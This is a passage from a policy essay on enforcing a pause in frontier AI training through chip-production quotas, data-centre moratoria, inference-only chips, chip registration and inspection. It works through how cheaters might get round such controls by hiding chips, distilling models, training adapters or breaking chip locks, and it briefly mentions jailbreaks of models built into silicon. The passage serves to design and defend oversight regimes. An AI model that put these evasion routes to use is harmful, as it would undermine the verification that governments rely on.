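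Phone and computer makers might welcome a limit that applied only to AI chips, at least at first, because it would free a great deal of capacity for other chips. AI now accounts for most of the demand for ordinary memory chips, and a gigabyte of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Some memory prices rose by more than 600% in 2025. Analysts expect shortages and high prices to shrink the computer market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026.

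But the memory makers would lose more than half their demand, and their industry has coped badly with sudden drops before. It had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and now has three, largely because companies built factories during booms and went bankrupt when prices fell. If one of the three failed during a pause, the world would have fewer suppliers when the pause ended. A quota that held output at its present level would avoid this because the factories would keep their current orders, and it would mainly disappoint people who had invested in growth.

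Closing whole factories would be much worse. The car industry's chip shortage during the Covid pandemic shows how expensive it can be to lack a part that nothing can replace. Car makers gave up their chip orders early in the pandemic and could not get them back when demand recovered. Cars sat in lots because they lacked chips worth a few dollars, and the industry lost an estimated $210 billion in 2021. Most of those chips were simple ones that do not need TSMC's best factories, so closing only the advanced factories would hit phones and computers harder than cars.

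Buyers of AI services would pay more too. Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age, but CNAS found that the H100, which came out in 2023, costs more to rent now than it did several years ago. A halt on production would push prices up further as businesses found new uses for existing models. Universities would suffer first, since they cannot pay as much as large companies. Anyone who already owned chips when production stopped would profit greatly and might come to support the halt.

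### Is a limit on factories harder to agree on?

A training cap mostly affects a few AI companies, and they could keep selling access to the models they already have. A production limit also takes business from TSMC, ASML, the memory makers and all their suppliers. The governments of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to accept losses in an industry they value highly. Critics therefore expect production limits to require much more political will than training limits. MIRI's decision to let the supply chain survive gives this view some support. Koopmanschap and Barten, who are optimistic about the technical side, leave legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of their analysis.

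The argument for limiting chip production instead of training is that a training cap is easy to sign but hard to enforce, because nobody outside a data centre can see what software it is running. Barnett and colleagues rate both monitoring hardware on chips and software that tracks what chips are doing as low in readiness, meaning that not even a working prototype exists. A factory for advanced chips costs $10 billion to $20 billion and depends on machines from a single company. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build one in secret today.

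They expect this to change. If better algorithms let people train dangerous models on fewer and simpler chips, a smaller and cruder factory would be enough, and somebody might be able to hide it. But even that factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied, so inspectors would lose the ability to find hidden data centres before hidden factories. The weak point of a production limit is more likely to be existing chips, which it does not cover.

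Barnett and colleagues also say that a country could impose the moratorium on its own as a last resort, and that this possibility might encourage rivals to negotiate. PauseAI points out that ASML's machines already have remote kill switches, mostly in case China invades Taiwan. Disabling the machines would be drastic and would not stop the factories in China that use older ones. The threat might persuade China to negotiate, or to build its own supply chain even faster.

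The critics' objections probably hold for a complete shutdown, but much less for a quota near today's output. Under such a quota, TSMC and the memory makers would keep their current sales, phone makers would stop losing capacity to AI, and governments would need inspectors at only a few dozen factories. The quota would limit the growth in chips over five years to a factor of 8 if it counted computing power and covered China. A government that could get agreement to that quota now would do better to accept it than to hold out two years for a complete halt, because by then the chip stock would have grown by a factor of 16.

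### Limiting data centres instead

Many politicians have tried to limit the data centres that hold the chips. Their reasons are mostly electricity prices, water use and noise, but a moratorium might still slow the growth of computing power.

A moratorium on new data centres is a weaker measure than halting chip production, because the chip factories keep running. Companies can store the chips, send them to another state or country, or use them to replace less energy-efficient chips in existing data centres. When the moratorium ends, stored chips need only a building and a power supply. Data-centre limits still have some effect on chip production because, as CNAS observes, a company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. A national or global moratorium could reduce production this way, while a local one would mostly move data-centre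 construction elsewhere.

Texas's pause on new data centres shows how projects can escape a local limit. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the state's main grid until they had audited the projects' use of power and water. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) reported that large customers had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and that about 90% of the requests came from data centres. But National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) noted that projects might escape the order if they generated all their own power or were in one of about 50 counties outside the main grid.

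In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to hold back permits. Some construction permits went through anyway, and the agency shut down its automated filing system to stop them, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November. The agency resumed its reviews later that month, before the audit came out, and soon approved an air-pollution permit for a $24 billion SpaceX project, as FOX 7 Austin reported in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

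Texas's pause on grid connections was supposed to last until the audit was complete. In early December the grid operator planned to finish the audit by the 10th and present its findings a week later, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The state's next governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January. Companies planning a data centre in Texas could have faced two pauses in six months, with an approval window between them. That pattern is bad for overhang because chips keep arriving during each pause and companies rush to install them when it lifts.

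New York imposed the first statewide data centre moratorium in July 2026, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). For up to a year, the state will not issue environmental permits for new data centres of 50 megawatts or more. The order does not cover local permits, applications that were already complete, or sites used mainly for research, medicine, education or manufacturing, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*.

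The 50-megawatt threshold would not protect against a dangerous training run. By Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion, 50 megawatts can power about 50,000 H100s, so a data centre just under the threshold could reach MIRI's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours.

Maine nearly acted first when its legislature passed a ban on data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026. The House then voted 72 to 65 for the bill, short of the two-thirds needed to override her (Budion, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*, 2026). Mills said she supported a moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million project at a closed mill in the town of Jay. In *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, she stressed the jobs the town had lost. Her objection over one town's project was enough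 to stop a statewide ban, which suggests how hard governments might find it to close TSMC.

Opposition to data centres is nevertheless growing in both parties. In California, cities and counties passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans between June and October 2026, according to La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers*. Oakland's measure lasts 45 days. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a federal ban on AI data centres until the country has national safeguards, as Ryan notes in *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Their bill comes closest to an AI pause, because it ties the end of the ban to safeguards instead of a water audit. But under it, TSMC could still sell its chips to data centres in every other country.

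## Replacing training chips with chips that only run existing models

In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) notes that 40 of 41 data-centre ballot measures went against the industry in November, but he thinks a construction ban isn't enough and wants governments to target the chips. He is one of the 26 researchers who proposed the "hardwired pause", in which factories would switch to making inference-only chips.

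### The plan in order

Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the working paper with Krueger, Fithian, the economist Barry Eichengreen and others, told Nautilus that it is a template that governments could adapt. The steps run roughly as follows:

1. The United States and China agree to stop training frontier models. Neither has to trust the other, but each must be able to check that the other has stopped.
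2. Factories stop making training-capable chips.
3. Governments register the existing chips and check that nobody is training new frontier models on them.
4. Factories start making inference-only chips, which governments could require to run only models that have passed safety tests.
5. As the new chips arrive, governments phase out the old ones, so that nobody can use them to restart the race.
6. The pause lasts about ten years.

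Chipmakers would keep much of their business under this plan, which weakens one of the main objections to closing factories. The fifth step also cuts the number of training-capable chips below its starting level, which a production limit cannot do. Theft would matter less too. Krueger says a smuggled inference-only chip could not advance the frontier, whereas a smuggled H100 can train a model as well as a legal one.

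### What decides how long it can last

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write in Mint that the pause could continue for a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. Fithian's main reassurance is that to get ahead of Astra, a cheater would have to hide an operation at least as large as Astra's, which has more than 100,000 chips. But a cheater would need fewer chips every year that algorithms improve.

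A rough calculation shows how quickly. A training run ten times as large as Astra's would take about a million of today's chips for the same four to six months. Suppose the world has ten million training-capable chips and governments find 99.9% of them. Krueger says the team's analysis suggests they could find even more. That leaves 10,000 hidden chips, and in the worst case one cheater owns them all. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, those chips become sufficient after

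years = ln(chips needed today ÷ chips hidden) ÷ ln(*g*)

| Yearly efficiency gain | Chips needed after 5 years | Chips needed after 10 years | Years until 10,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 132,000 | 17,000 | 11.4 |
| 1.7 (half the pace in the five-year example) | 64,000 | 4,100 | 8.4 |
| 3 (the pace in the five-year example) | 4,100 | 17 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 130 | Less than 1 | 2.6 |

On these assumptions, a pause can last ten years only if efficiency grows by less than about 1.6 times a year, which is much slower than any of the central estimates for recent years.

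Progress would probably slow under a hardwired pause. Researchers have to train models to test new methods, and they would have fewer chips for this as governments phased out the old ones. A training cap doesn't have this effect, because it lets every laboratory run small experiments on a growing stock of hardware. Still, the three professors concede in Mint that inspectors may never detect somebody training a small model on a single computer, and many useful experiments are small. Ten years therefore looks optimistic unless governments also restrict efficiency research.

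### What training needs and inference doesn't

A language model answers a question by passing it forward through many layers of arithmetic to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model's weights don't change during this process. The chip has to read the weights quickly and store the conversation so far, but it can discard most intermediate results.

Training starts with the same forward pass and then adds several things:

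- **A backward pass.** The computer compares the prediction with the right answer and works back through the layers, calculating how each weight contributed to the error. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass.
- **Stored activations.** The backward pass uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, so the chip has to keep them or calculate them again.
- **Weight updates.** The computer changes every weight slightly and begins again. A common training recipe keeps about 16 bytes of data for each weight, including a running record of past corrections, while inference can manage with two bytes or fewer. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes to run this way and 128 gigabytes to train, before counting activations.
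- **Heavy traffic between chips.** Thousands of chips work on different batches of text at once and must combine their corrections before each update.

A chip designer can make each of these difficult.

| Training needs | An inference-only chip could have |
|---|---|
| A backward pass | A fixed order of operations that only runs a model forward |
| Stored activations | Little memory that a program can write to |
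| Weight updates | Weights built permanently into the silicon, or a lock that accepts only approved weights |
| Heavy traffic between chips | Slow connections to other chips |

Limiting writable memory or the connections between chips would also hurt inference, because long conversations take up a lot of writable memory and a large model has to run across many well-connected chips. Blocking training by removing an operation is difficult, because the backward pass, like the forward pass, consists mostly of matrix multiplication. A chip that can multiply any two matrices in any order can probably train, if slowly. The strongest restrictions are therefore the fixed order of operations and the fixed weights.

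### Chips that exist

Many companies sell chips for inference, but few of those chips are limited to inference as the plan requires. The newsletter article *Cerebras* describes OpenAI's deal to use 750 megawatts of computing from Cerebras, whose enormous chips generate text very quickly but can also train models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists Groq, Amazon's Inferentia and a chip called Sohu as hardware specialised for inference, but notes that someone has already described how to train on Inferentia. It suggests that some existing chips may already be poor enough at training because they perform operations in an inflexible order. But a determined government would put a lot of effort into getting around such limits.

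Much of the new inference hardware also depends on general-purpose chips. *Tools For The Job* explains the two phases of inference in an account of recent industry deals. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time and spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Nvidia bought Groq's inference business for $20 billion in December 2025 and now pairs Groq's chips for decode with its own for prefill. AMD and Amazon have similar arrangements with Cerebras. The hardwired pause would ban the kind of chip these systems use for prefill, so factories could not simply make more of the inference hardware they already sell.

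The HC1, a chip from the Toronto startup Taalas, comes closest to the plan. The weights of one small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, are built permanently into its transistors. *Hardwired*, another newsletter article, reports the company's claim that the HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200. It draws about 200 watts. Nobody had published independent tests of those figures when the article came out. AMD has since agreed to buy Taalas, according to Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference*.

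The HC1 would fit well with the production limits in the previous section, because it uses neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. Governments could shut down the production lines for both and still allow chips like this one. But Llama 3.1 8B, which is tiny by current standards, fills a chip of 815 square millimetres. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 such chips working together, and Taalas's figures for one small model are weak evidence of how well that would work.

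Analysts quoted by Network World doubt that many businesses will want hardware tied to a single model, because the chip becomes obsolete when the model does. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday make the same point in Mint but use it to argue for their plan, since frontier models would go out of date more slowly under a pause. They are right about the market's main objection, but businesses would still have to buy different chips for different jobs. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, expects model-specific chips to suit only predictable work at very large scale.

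### How bad at training must the new chips be?

"Impractical for training" needs a numerical definition, because the pause would create a very large market for inference-only chips. In the five-year example, factories add 1,023 times the original stock of chips. Suppose all of them are inference-only chips, governments have retired every old chip by the end, and algorithms improve as before. The result then depends on how useful each new chip is for training, compared with a normal chip of the same speed.

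| Usefulness for training | Training capacity after five years (start = 1) | Potential effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 249 |
| 1% | 10 | 2,490 |
| 10% | 102 | 24,900 |

A thousandfold increase in chips that are 99% worse at training than normal ones would still leave the world with ten times the training capacity it had at the start. To do no worse than an immediate halt in chip production, the new chips would have to be about 1,000 times worse at training than normal ones. Like the earlier figures, these are upper bounds.

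A quota would make the engineering much easier. If factories kept making chips at the present rate, they would add about 7 times the original stock in five years, and chips with 1% of normal usefulness would leave a factor of 17 instead of 2,490. Governments should limit the number of inference-only chips until independent engineers have tried hard to train models on them and failed.

A lock that accepts only approved models raises a similar problem. If the chip could physically run any model, a cheater who broke the lock or stole its key could load new weights at will. A lock is useful as a second barrier, but relying on it alone means assuming that no major intelligence agency will break it within ten years.

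### What would still accumulate

If the new chips cannot train models, better algorithms will have little hardware to run on when the pause ends. However, researchers would keep some of those algorithms in reserve, and any hidden cluster could use them. Inference-only chips might also speed up the discovery of new methods. A model approved for general use could suggest ideas, write code and check proofs, and far more copies of it would be running than today. The copies could not test most of their ideas on inference-only chips, but someone with a few old training chips could test the best ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers running classifiers over people's prompts and the models' answers to catch forbidden research. Because inference takes few chips, governments could have high confidence in this method only if they monitored nearly every cluster.

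Factories would also keep growing and improving. TSMC's engineers would learn to make smaller transistors whether the chips were for training or inference. At the growth rate in the five-year example, factories would be producing computing power 1,024 times as fast at the end as on the first day. If they could switch back to training-capable chips immediately, they would need only about six hours to match the computing power of the world's original stock.

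Factories could not quickly switch back to making training chips. An advanced chip takes several months to make, and companies would first need a design for it. If the inference-only chips used no high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging, the production lines for those would also have shrunk. Rebuilding them would delay the restart further, which would help prevent a jump. If output instead stayed at today's rate, factories would still need about nine months after switching to replace the original stock of training-capable chips.

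If chips that only run existing models replaced training chips, much of the hardware overhang would build up in factories instead of data centres, as it would under a quota on AI chips. This is an improvement because governments would have months to notice a factory changing its production, whereas an owner can start a training run on stored chips immediately.

### Moving part of the training to inference-only chips

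Reinforcement learning is the biggest technical problem for the plan. Developers use this form of training to improve models' reasoning. A model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is ordinary inference.

The share of the work a cheater could move to the replacement chips depends on how many of its attempts the model learns from. Generating a token takes about two operations for each weight, and learning from it takes about six. If the model learns from every attempt, generation accounts for 25% of the operations. If it learns from only one attempt in ten, generation accounts for 77%. Generation takes a larger share of chip time, because chips do less useful arithmetic per second when generating text than when learning. If they do a tenth as much,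 generation takes 77% of the time in the first case and 97% in the second.

These proportions are illustrative, since the true ones vary between training runs. But if a cheater could move all of the generation to inference-only chips, this stage would need between a quarter and a thirtieth as many training-capable chips.

In practice, reinforcement learning would be hard to run on these chips, because the weights change after every round and the next attempts should come from the updated model. A chip with permanent weights would keep producing attempts from the old model, and a lock that accepted only approved models would reject the update. Holliday says the chips would prevent anyone, human or AI, from training new models on them, which seems right for the whole cycle of reinforcement learning.

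A cheater could exploit two gaps. The first is distillation, which means using hidden chips to train another model on an approved model's correct solutions. This requires no changes to the approved model and would work for a round or two, though probably with diminishing returns. The second gap is in the HC1. *Hardwired* notes that the chip has some ordinary memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that change the main model's behavior. A cheater could train an adapter on a few old chips, load it onto thousands of HC1s to generate attempts, and repeat. An adapter can't turn a small model into a frontier one, but it could make a strong model noticeably better at a dangerous task.

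Governments could close the second gap by requiring approval for adapters too. The professors' article in Mint doesn't discuss reinforcement learning. Their argument about scale still applies to pre-training, which a cheater cannot move to inference-only chips. Building a completely new frontier model would therefore remain difficult, but improving an old one would be much easier.

Extra inference would weaken a hardwired pause, just as it weakens a training cap. Besides longer reasoning and repeated attempts, Ansari mentions having several models answer together and giving a model software for carrying out long tasks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become too similar for rules to rely on the difference. The hardwired pause would make progress from extra inference cheaper, because it would direct the whole chip industry toward fast inference.

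How serious this is depends on the models that exist when the pause starts. Barnett and colleagues point out that limits on training become less relevant if one of those models is already dangerous. The requirement to run only approved models would then be the most important part of the plan. Governments might have to approve a weaker model than the best one available, which companies would strongly resist.

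### When the mistake is in the silicon

A company can fix an ordinary model in an afternoon by sending out new weights. The Finnish electronics site ETN notes in *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea* that a model built into silicon cannot be corrected or replaced without a new chip. If somebody found a jailbreak (a prompt that makes the model ignore its safety rules) two years into the pause, millions of identical chips would have the same flaw.

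Taalas can change the model by altering only two of the chip's metal layers, but Network World reports that this applies only to chips that have not left the factory. Owners of chips that have already shipped could put filters around the model to block known attacks, or load an adapter that corrects its behaviour. Filters are safer for the pause because they don't change the model. Adapters would probably work better against a deep flaw, but they need writable memory, which a cheater could use for training. Allowing only approved adapters is a reasonable compromise, as long as governments can approve an urgent fix in days.

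The model's knowledge would also become outdated. Owners could give it search results and recent documents, but after eight or nine years it might handle new programming languages or scientific methods badly. A chip that loads approved weights from memory would avoid this and be easier to repair, but it would also be easier to misuse. So it might make sense to use permanent weights for the strongest models and replaceable weights for models too weak to be dangerous.

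Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday's caveats in Mint include impatient politicians and an incomplete census of old chips, but not flaws in the silicon. They also warn that frontier model developers could become privileged monopolists. A company whose model went into most of the world's chips would face no new frontier competitor for ten years, so governments would have to regulate its prices or make it license the model to others.

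### The changeover

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates inference-only manufacturing as moderately feasible and estimates that preparation would take one to four years. At today's rate of output, factories would then need about nine months to replace the computing power of the existing stock, assuming the new chips handled as much inference as the old ones. The replacement would therefore be complete about 21 months to four years and nine months after the start. In the slowest case, a five-year halt would have only about three months left. The plan makes much more sense for the intended ten years.

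Governments would do better to stop making normal chips at once and accept a shortage, though they would be tempted to let factories keep making them until the new chips were ready. In the five-year example, that would multiply the stock of training-capable chips by 4 if the wait took one year, and by 256 if it took four. At first the shortage would be milder than it sounds, because developers could rent out for inference the huge numbers of chips they had been using for frontier training. After a year or two, growing demand would probably have used up that spare capacity, and politicians would come under pressure to let the factories restart. Funding the design of inference-only chips before there is any agreement would shorten the shortage, and would cost very little if the pause never happened.

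### Scientific preserves

Some research requires training models that nobody would call dangerous, such as models that predict the weather or protein shapes. For this work, the professors suggest scientific preserves under international control, where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared projects that others could inspect. They say this might be possible with enough cooperation, but their article doesn't specify how large a preserve should be, where it would be, or who would choose the projects.

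The hardest of these questions is how large the preserve should be. At the start of the pause, a preserve with 1,000 chips could do only about 1% of Astra's training run in the time the original run took. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the preserve could match the whole run after 4.2 years. A preserve kept small enough to be harmless for ten years would soon be too small for much of the science, so inspectors would have to check what each project was training as well as count the chips.

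Preserves could also be the best place for safety research that involves training models, which would address some people's fear that a pause would stop this research. But the experiments could also reveal more efficient ways to train, and a hidden project could use these if the researchers published them, as a rule of openness would normally require. The host government could also seize the chips. Spreading them over several countries, with too few in each for a frontier training run, would reduce that risk at first, but the number needed for such a run would fall every year.

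## Registering, monitoring and retiring the chips that exist

Under a hardwired pause, replacing the world's training-capable chips would take years, and a production halt would not replace them at all. Even if every chip factory stopped tomorrow, a company could still start a frontier training run on the chips it already has. Some plans track only new chips, because these soon far outnumber the old ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* rejects this approach because the danger depends on how many chips go unmonitored, however small their share of the world's total. The approach also fails during a production halt, because no new chips are being made.

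Governments have to find the existing chips, register them, move them to places where inspectors can watch them, and decide how to retire them. They can't rely on owners to come forward. MIRI expects the US and Chinese governments each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

### Following the paperwork

Most of the chips would be easy to find. A data centre with 100,000 of them uses a lot of land and power. MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably also find one with 10,000, but it is unsure about 1,000 and expects real difficulty below 100.

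For the smaller sites, investigators would depend mostly on records. Nvidia has records of its buyers, customs offices log shipments, and a company that deducts the cost of its chips on its tax return has already reported them to the government. Officials could also interview the technicians who build data centres.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, found Chinese government records showing that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, bundled into much larger contracts. It also found trade data on 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China.

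At MIRI's price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, those shipments would hold about 430 chips. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If both figures are roughly right, the shipments account for about one smuggled chip in 1,500. Governments would find a much larger share, because they can demand private records. China's own officials could also find many smuggled chips in ordinary Chinese data centres, but American officials would have no sales records to check China's list against.

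Nvidia's records also cover less of China's stock than they used to. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. An agreement would have to provide access to Huawei's records as well.

Governments could improve the records before they reach any agreement. CNAS (2025) suggested that the US agency in charge of export controls require notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported to another country or transferred to a new owner. It also wanted chip designers to add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. Sellers can also check a buyer's corporate filings before a sale, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that this can't show what happens to the chip afterwards.

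### Sixteen chips and 120 days

MIRI's agreement leaves sets of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. An owner may keep a larger set only at a site that inspectors know about and can visit. The limit applies to memory as well as speed. Chips in different buildings count as one set if fast cables connect them or they work on the same job.

The rule is meant to stop anyone from secretly assembling enough hardware for a banned training run. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone who split 100,000 chips into groups of 16 would need 6,250 addresses, and making the chips work together would still break the rule. MIRI says the 16-chip limit might have to fall to 8, but smaller clusters are harder to find.

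The procedure for larger sets is as follows:

1. Within 120 days, each country finds them, moves them to declared sites and submits a register. The register lists each chip's location, type and serial number, and how the chips connect to one another.
2. The country updates the register at least every 90 days.
3. Anyone who wants to move chips gives 14 days' notice and waits for approval. Inspectors may watch the move.
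4. Broken and surplus chips stay on the register until inspectors certify their destruction. Otherwise an owner could report working chips as scrap and keep them.

Large data centres would stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their machines to a larger, declared site and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. Finding the large data centres might take days or weeks, but moving the smaller clusters could take longer because the declared sites may first need more space and power.

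MIRI also considers doing this in stages, with ten days to declare data centres above 100,000 chips and another 30 days for those above 10,000. That would suit a new inspectorate with few staff, but it would give owners of smaller clusters time to hide them. It would be better to make every owner report at once and stage the inspections, since owners can fill in a form much faster than they can move a data centre.

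Military and intelligence agencies also have large clusters, and they will not want foreign inspectors inside. MIRI would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites and admits that other countries might find this unfair. Less intrusive checks are also risky, because a government that wanted to cheat would probably do it at one of those sites.

Critics have called this kind of tracking a surveillance state. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares the tracking to American rules for drugs such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections. Its guess is that similar rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. It notes that in January 2026 the Trump administration began making chipmakers check who their customers are and how well those customers guard their chips. The comparison is fair for factories and data centres, but it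 would fit less well if governments ever had to lower the 16-chip limit far enough to cover home computers.

### Plan A's sites, and what happens if the deal fails

Plan A begins in much the same way. Each country would move its chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", where the other country's auditors could check how they were being used. The plan aims to find 98.5% of existing chips in order to prevent secret training. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan's authors calculated that a project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

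The plan also prepares for an open breakout, in which a country throws out the auditors and starts training on its registered chips. *Executive summary* quotes a passage from the plan in which China puts its new data centres in Canada and the United States puts its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese sites, and China destroys its chips first. The roles are reversed in Mongolia. The plan calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

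Forethought explains that the chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. If China detected cheating, it could stop sending messages to the American chips, and they would shut down. A cheater would gain nothing by blocking the messages, because that would also shut the chips down. But the owner would still have the chips and could try to break the lock. The plan relies on destroying the chips to prevent that.

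Existing chips are the weak point here. When the deal begins, nearly all of them will be in domestic data centres, out of the rival's reach, and none will have been designed to need foreign permission to run. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* concedes that the technology might not be ready in time and suggests cruder kill switches until it is. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, accepts that building more data centres makes sense only if this threat of destruction is reliable. That is a reason to move or retire existing chips early, while both countries still want the deal to work.

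### How many chips is 1.5%?

If the world had about 6.7 million chips, the 1.5% expected to be missed under Plan A would be 100,000, the low end of Fithian's estimate of how many Astra used. With the ten million chips assumed for the hardwired pause, it would be 150,000.

Astra's chips were probably newer than the H100, which makes this less alarming. If each did the work of 2.5 H100s, the run used the equivalent of 250,000 H100s, and 150,000 hidden H100s would take about seven to ten months to repeat it instead of four to six.

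The missing chips would also belong to different owners in different countries. Plan A puts China's share of the world's computing power before the deal at 8%. If inspectors missed 1.5% of that share, a Chinese project would have about 12,000 of the ten million chips, roughly an eighth of the number behind Astra.

Waiting makes the same percentage of missing chips more dangerous, because the total keeps growing. In Plan A's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, and 1.5% of those would be three million. Plan A assumes that a hidden project would have about 500,000, and still expects it to advance slowly because it would have far less computing power than the leading companies had before the deal. The minimum size at which a hidden project matters depends on the algorithms it can get, but an inspector should care more about the number of missing chips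 than the percentage.

### Telling permitted work from forbidden work

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. These checks would show whether anyone had removed chips, but not what the chips were being used for, because a rack looks the same whether it is running a model for customers or training a new one.

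Inspectors can measure power, heat and network traffic from outside the chips, without reading anybody's data. These measurements give some clues about whether the chips are training a model or serving customers, because the heavy traffic of a training run goes on for weeks, while customers' demand rises and falls over the day. Inspectors can also replace the fast cables between chips with slow ones. MIRI says that, with the algorithms of 2025, chips connected this way could run models but not train large ones.

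*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that measuring what share of a site's work is training reveals too little to catch secret development. For example, if a site with 100,000 H100s reports that only 5% of its work is training, that 5% could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six days at the speed used earlier for the training cap.

Inspectors would learn more if the operator had to declare every job. They could then pick some jobs at random, run them again on a computer they trust and compare the results. If a fraction *f* of the declarations is false and inspectors check *n* of them, then

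chance of missing every false declaration = (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of the records are false, 60 checks leave less than a 5% chance of missing them all. If only 1% are false, 60 checks would miss them all more than half the time, and inspectors would need about 300 to get the chance below 5% again. Comparing a repeated job with its record is also a little harder than these figures assume, because chips can round numbers differently when they repeat a job.

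Rerunning declared jobs doesn't detect undeclared ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a way for an operator to prove that no undeclared work ran on a cluster. Inspectors would still have to examine the declared jobs to decide whether they are legal.

Companies and armies will also want to keep their data private. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes equipment that engineers could add to existing chips and, in principle, build from parts already on sale. Confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form. The system would still need guards and inspectors to make sure nobody had rewired it.

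Much of this is still at the design stage. Astral Codex Ten says the technology Plan A needs would take one or two years to prepare. MIRI uses an estimate of two to five years for good monitoring features inside the chips, and hopes that adding them to existing chips would take one or two. Rodriguez and Cox say engineers should be building verification devices now.

Until monitoring tools are ready, MIRI's rule is that owners must switch off any group of chips if inspectors can't tell what it is doing, and inspectors check that it stays off. This is a good default for preventing a breakout, since anyone can verify that a building is drawing almost no power. Applying it to most of the world's chips for two years would be expensive, so governments that might want a pause later have a strong reason to pay for the tools now.

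### Inspectors inside the laboratory

Chip monitoring can miss work that needs few chips, such as a small experiment that leads to a much better training method. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement proposed keeping Chinese officials and AI researchers constantly present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, so that they could see the research itself. The commenter would also allow only researchers with security clearances to work on advanced AI, and would make it a serious crime for them to share what they learned.

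There are milder precedents for permanent inspectors. MIRI notes that two government inspectors work full time at every American commercial nuclear plant, and that American slaughterhouses can't operate without inspectors on site.

Another commenter pointed out that AI inspectors would learn more than meat inspectors do. If a laboratory discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know, and each could secretly use it. The first commenter agreed that this would be very dangerous, but thought it better than letting the whole world know, because it would at least gain time.

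The objection seems right. MIRI's draft forbids inspectors to take data out of the building, which may prevent them from stealing files, but they would still remember the ideas they saw. Inspectors would be most useful where the parties expect a laboratory to do little or no secret research, because an unexpected experiment would then stand out. If a laboratory is still improving its methods, inspectors could spread the knowledge that the pause is meant to contain.

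### Four ways to retire a chip

Registered chips are fairly safe while inspectors can watch them. But if the deal collapses, the chips' owners can train on them with every algorithm discovered in the meantime. In the five-year example, that allows a 243-fold jump even with an immediate halt to chip production. To shrink the jump further, governments have to reduce the stock of existing chips.

The cheapest way to retire chips is to let them wear out and not replace them. If 10% of the remaining chips failed each year, 59% would be left after five years; at 20% a year, 33% would be left. Hidden chips wear out too, and their owner would struggle to replace them. But chips in storage may last much longer than chips in use, so someone planning to cheat later would keep some switched off.

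**Buy-back.** Governments could offer to buy the chips instead. At MIRI's price, ten million H100s would cost taxpayers about $310 billion, less than half of what five American technology companies plan to spend on capital projects in 2026. The price could be higher, because rents for old chips have risen and would rise again during a shortage. The American constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, so a compulsory programme there might cost about as much as a voluntary one.

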